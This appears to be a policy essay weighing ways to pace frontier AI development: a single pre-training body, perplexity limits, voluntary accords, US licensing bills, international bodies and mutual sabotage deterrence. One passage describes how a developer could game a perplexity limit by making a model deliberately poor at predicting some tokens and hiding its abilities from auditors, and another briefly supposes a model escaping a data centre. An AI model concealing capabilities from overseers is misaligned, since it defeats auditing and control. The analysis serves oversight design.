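Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on new technologies, would rely more on software for coordination. She argues that people have studied the dangers of having many AI powers far more than the dangers of having one, and that having many might be less bad. When rivals each follow their own interest, all can end up worse off. Duettmann thinks AI could help them avoid this by making agreements easier to find, negotiate and enforce. For instance, two programs that could read each other's code could check what the other would do before agreeing.

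She also wants to make each centre harder to conquer. Her example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each component access only to what it needs. An intruder who breaks into one part can't easily reach the rest, and engineers have proved mathematically that this isolation works.

Such tools would help developers that want an agreement but can't trust one another, though they would do less to restrain a developer that preferred to race. Reading code also reveals little about a neural network, because its behaviour depends on billions of weights that researchers can only partly interpret. Duettmann concedes that another of her suggestions, encryption that lets companies train a model together without revealing it, is not ready for large AI systems.

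### One body trains and many companies sell

In the narrowest proposed monopoly, the law would limit a central western body to pre-training and safety testing, and more than five companies would adapt and sell its models. The body couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying, and it would have no western rival to race. England and Wales organise electricity in a similar way, with a regulated monopoly running the high-voltage lines while other companies compete to sell power.

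The ban would be hard to enforce. To test a model properly, the body's staff would have to turn it into working agents, including ones that can do AI research. The body would therefore have powerful AI of its own before anyone else did. Even supporters of the idea say more work is needed to establish whether the law could limit the body's power.

The companies could still race in the later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training results but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. If private companies did this training, they could sell models much more capable than the ones the central body had tested.

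### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting AI development without giving one developer a monopoly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers showing that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismisses the evolving limits as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

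In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) recommends comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

1. A tester splits the text into *T* tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The tester records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. These probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on.

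Perplexity is then

1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*T*)

where *p*ₜ is the last probability. Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers to train a model that scored below an agreed figure until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

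Perplexity is a definite number, and researchers have used it for years to forecast how strong a model will be, but it measures only pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have missed most of that progress.

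In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75). At that rate, developers would need about 23 months to make a year's normal progress. The true delay could be shorter, because developers under a limit would put more effort into other kinds of training. Ivanov also doubts that the estimate applies reliably to closed models.

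Developers also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first model's perplexity is 7.4, the second's is 12.2, because it makes fewer but harder predictions. An auditor could correct for this by measuring performance per character.

Deliberate cheating is harder to correct. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model which never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, yet could still be extremely capable. A developer could cheat more subtly by making a model extremely bad at predicting a few tokens. If the model gave a one-in-a-billion chance, instead of one in seven, to tokens that make up 1 per cent of a text, its perplexity would rise by about a fifth. Auditors would need to read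 the training code and data to catch this, and might also have to retrain the model to reveal abilities the developer had hidden.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that such a limit would give developers an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the delay to find better ways of training models.

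Leaving training methods unused could create a danger later, because a company that broke the agreement could adopt them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because delay is valuable and developers could improve a weak standard once it existed. But they want an independent body to judge compliance, and Pachocki doesn't name one.

An alternative is to limit research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and let an auditor check the figures. In its example, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses to make AI more capable from 64 per cent to 19, and shifts most of the difference to serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves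 itself, by a year. The plan depends on whether auditors can tell capability research from safety research, although the same experiment can serve both.

### Agreements between competitors

American developers already have a framework that could contain such limits. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with Donald Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The audits would be independent, and Trump plans a ten-person oversight board (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). But the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord includes something like Ostrom's monitors,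 but no penalties that rise with repeated offences.

Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law, which normally bars rivals from agreeing to offer customers less. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

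The complaint is less than three months old, but even if it fails, it could make companies reluctant to talk to each other. Ostrom's fishers and farmers needed governments to let them organise, and AI developers may need the same permission. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Limits that each company adopts separately would be easier to defend in court than a joint agreement, but easier to abandon.

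### Licences and inspectors

A law would avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same regulator aren't conspiring. Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so federal and state regulators would overlap.

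| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | A revised bill with evaluations and power to block models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | A release rule may come too late if a model is dangerous inside the company |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

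The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Developers would then bear more of the damage they cause, much as Ostrom's farmers suffered if they ruined their own canal. But 18 months is a long wait, since three competing labs in Gan's model would finish the race in that time.

Licensing also fails if the regulator depends on the company it inspects. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA, which had continued to call the aircraft safe, grounded it a day after the Europeans did.

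Having several regulators probably saved lives here, because each could ban the aircraft from its own country's airspace. But a country that refuses to license an AI model can still be harmed if the model escapes from a data centre elsewhere. Developers could also move to a country with weaker rules, and a government might tolerate a risky company because that company was ahead of foreign rivals.

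### One international rule-maker or several?

Common rules between states would make such moves less useful, but they raise the question of who should write them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, argues that a central body would have more political power and avoid duplicated work, but might be slow, brittle and unable to attract many members without weakening its rules. Trade talks, for example, took longer as more countries joined. The first round, in 1947, involved 23 countries and took seven months, while the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, involved 123 and took more than seven years.

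When several bodies cover the same issue, countries can take it to whichever one suits them, which is called forum shopping. This can help them escape strict rules, but it can also get around a deadlock. In 1997, supporters of a landmine ban left stalled United Nations talks and completed a treaty outside them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that the details matter most. They think a well-designed central body could help, but locking in a bad one might be worse than having none.

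Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue more firmly for several bodies. They compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central government and can route traffic around a broken link. If governments try different rules, some will fail and others can copy the successes. They concede that the internet's openness helped harmful information spread and that engineers had to add security later. Adding security later works only if the first failures are survivable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* also accepts differing national rules, but it is about how banks, hospitals and cities adopt AI, where a mistake is less likely to spread worldwide.

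### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also restrain one another without common rules. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a deterrent they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and then, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Because every country would expect this response, none would try.

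The threat of sabotage depends on rivals noticing the attempt in time and knowing what to destroy. A better training method takes up no space and may leave no sign visible by satellite. Sabotage could also make a programme more secretive. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq built a larger, hidden nuclear weapons programme.

Both sides would also have to agree roughly on what counts as a decisive lead, or one might attack a project the other thought was allowed. If the US and China were advancing at the same reckless pace, each would have to risk war to stop a danger it was also creating.

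### Leaving and stopping

The four designs divide control in different places.

| Design | Can people or members leave? | Can anyone stop a dangerous step everywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| One pre-training body | Customers and product staff can; pre-training researchers have one western employer | No; its monopoly covers only western pre-training |
| Common capability limits | Yes, and companies can abandon the limits | No, unless every developer takes part and someone enforces them |
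| State licensing | People can move abroad, and companies may be able to | Only within each state's reach |
| Mutual deterrence | People can move between powers if their governments allow it | Only by force, and only if a rival detects the step |

No design fully passes both tests, because they conflict. A developer that can leave with its weights and chips can take the dangerous step somewhere else, but if a rule applies everywhere, nobody can escape it when it is wrong.

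The conflict is weaker for critics than for inventors. Bayle needed a home and a printer, and a critic of an AI company needs a livelihood and access to evidence, but not a huge training run. A worldwide ban on certain runs could therefore leave researchers free to change employers, publish criticism and speak to inspectors. State licensing could leave them the same freedoms within one country if the law protected them. But Columbus needed ships, and somebody with an unpopular idea for building AI may need computing power that only a licence would allow.

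The number of approvals a licence requires then matters a great deal. Suppose five independent bodies review each large training run, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it.

| Approvals required | Chance of allowing a dangerous run | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| Three of five | 0.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| All five | 0.001 per cent | 41 per cent |

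Columbus benefited from something like a rule that lets any one body approve a project. A rule requiring unanimity gives every body a veto. A majority rule makes both wrong approvals and wrong refusals rare, but only if the bodies don't all rely on the same tests or advisers. It would also require the US and China to accept decisions they had voted against, which neither has offered to do.

A treaty could allow countries to leave and still keep its members if leaving would hurt them enough. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets members withdraw after four years but restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. Every member of the United Nations has joined. An AI treaty could cut off advanced chips to any country that left. That would slow its next large training run, but the country could keep using the chips and model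 weights it already had.
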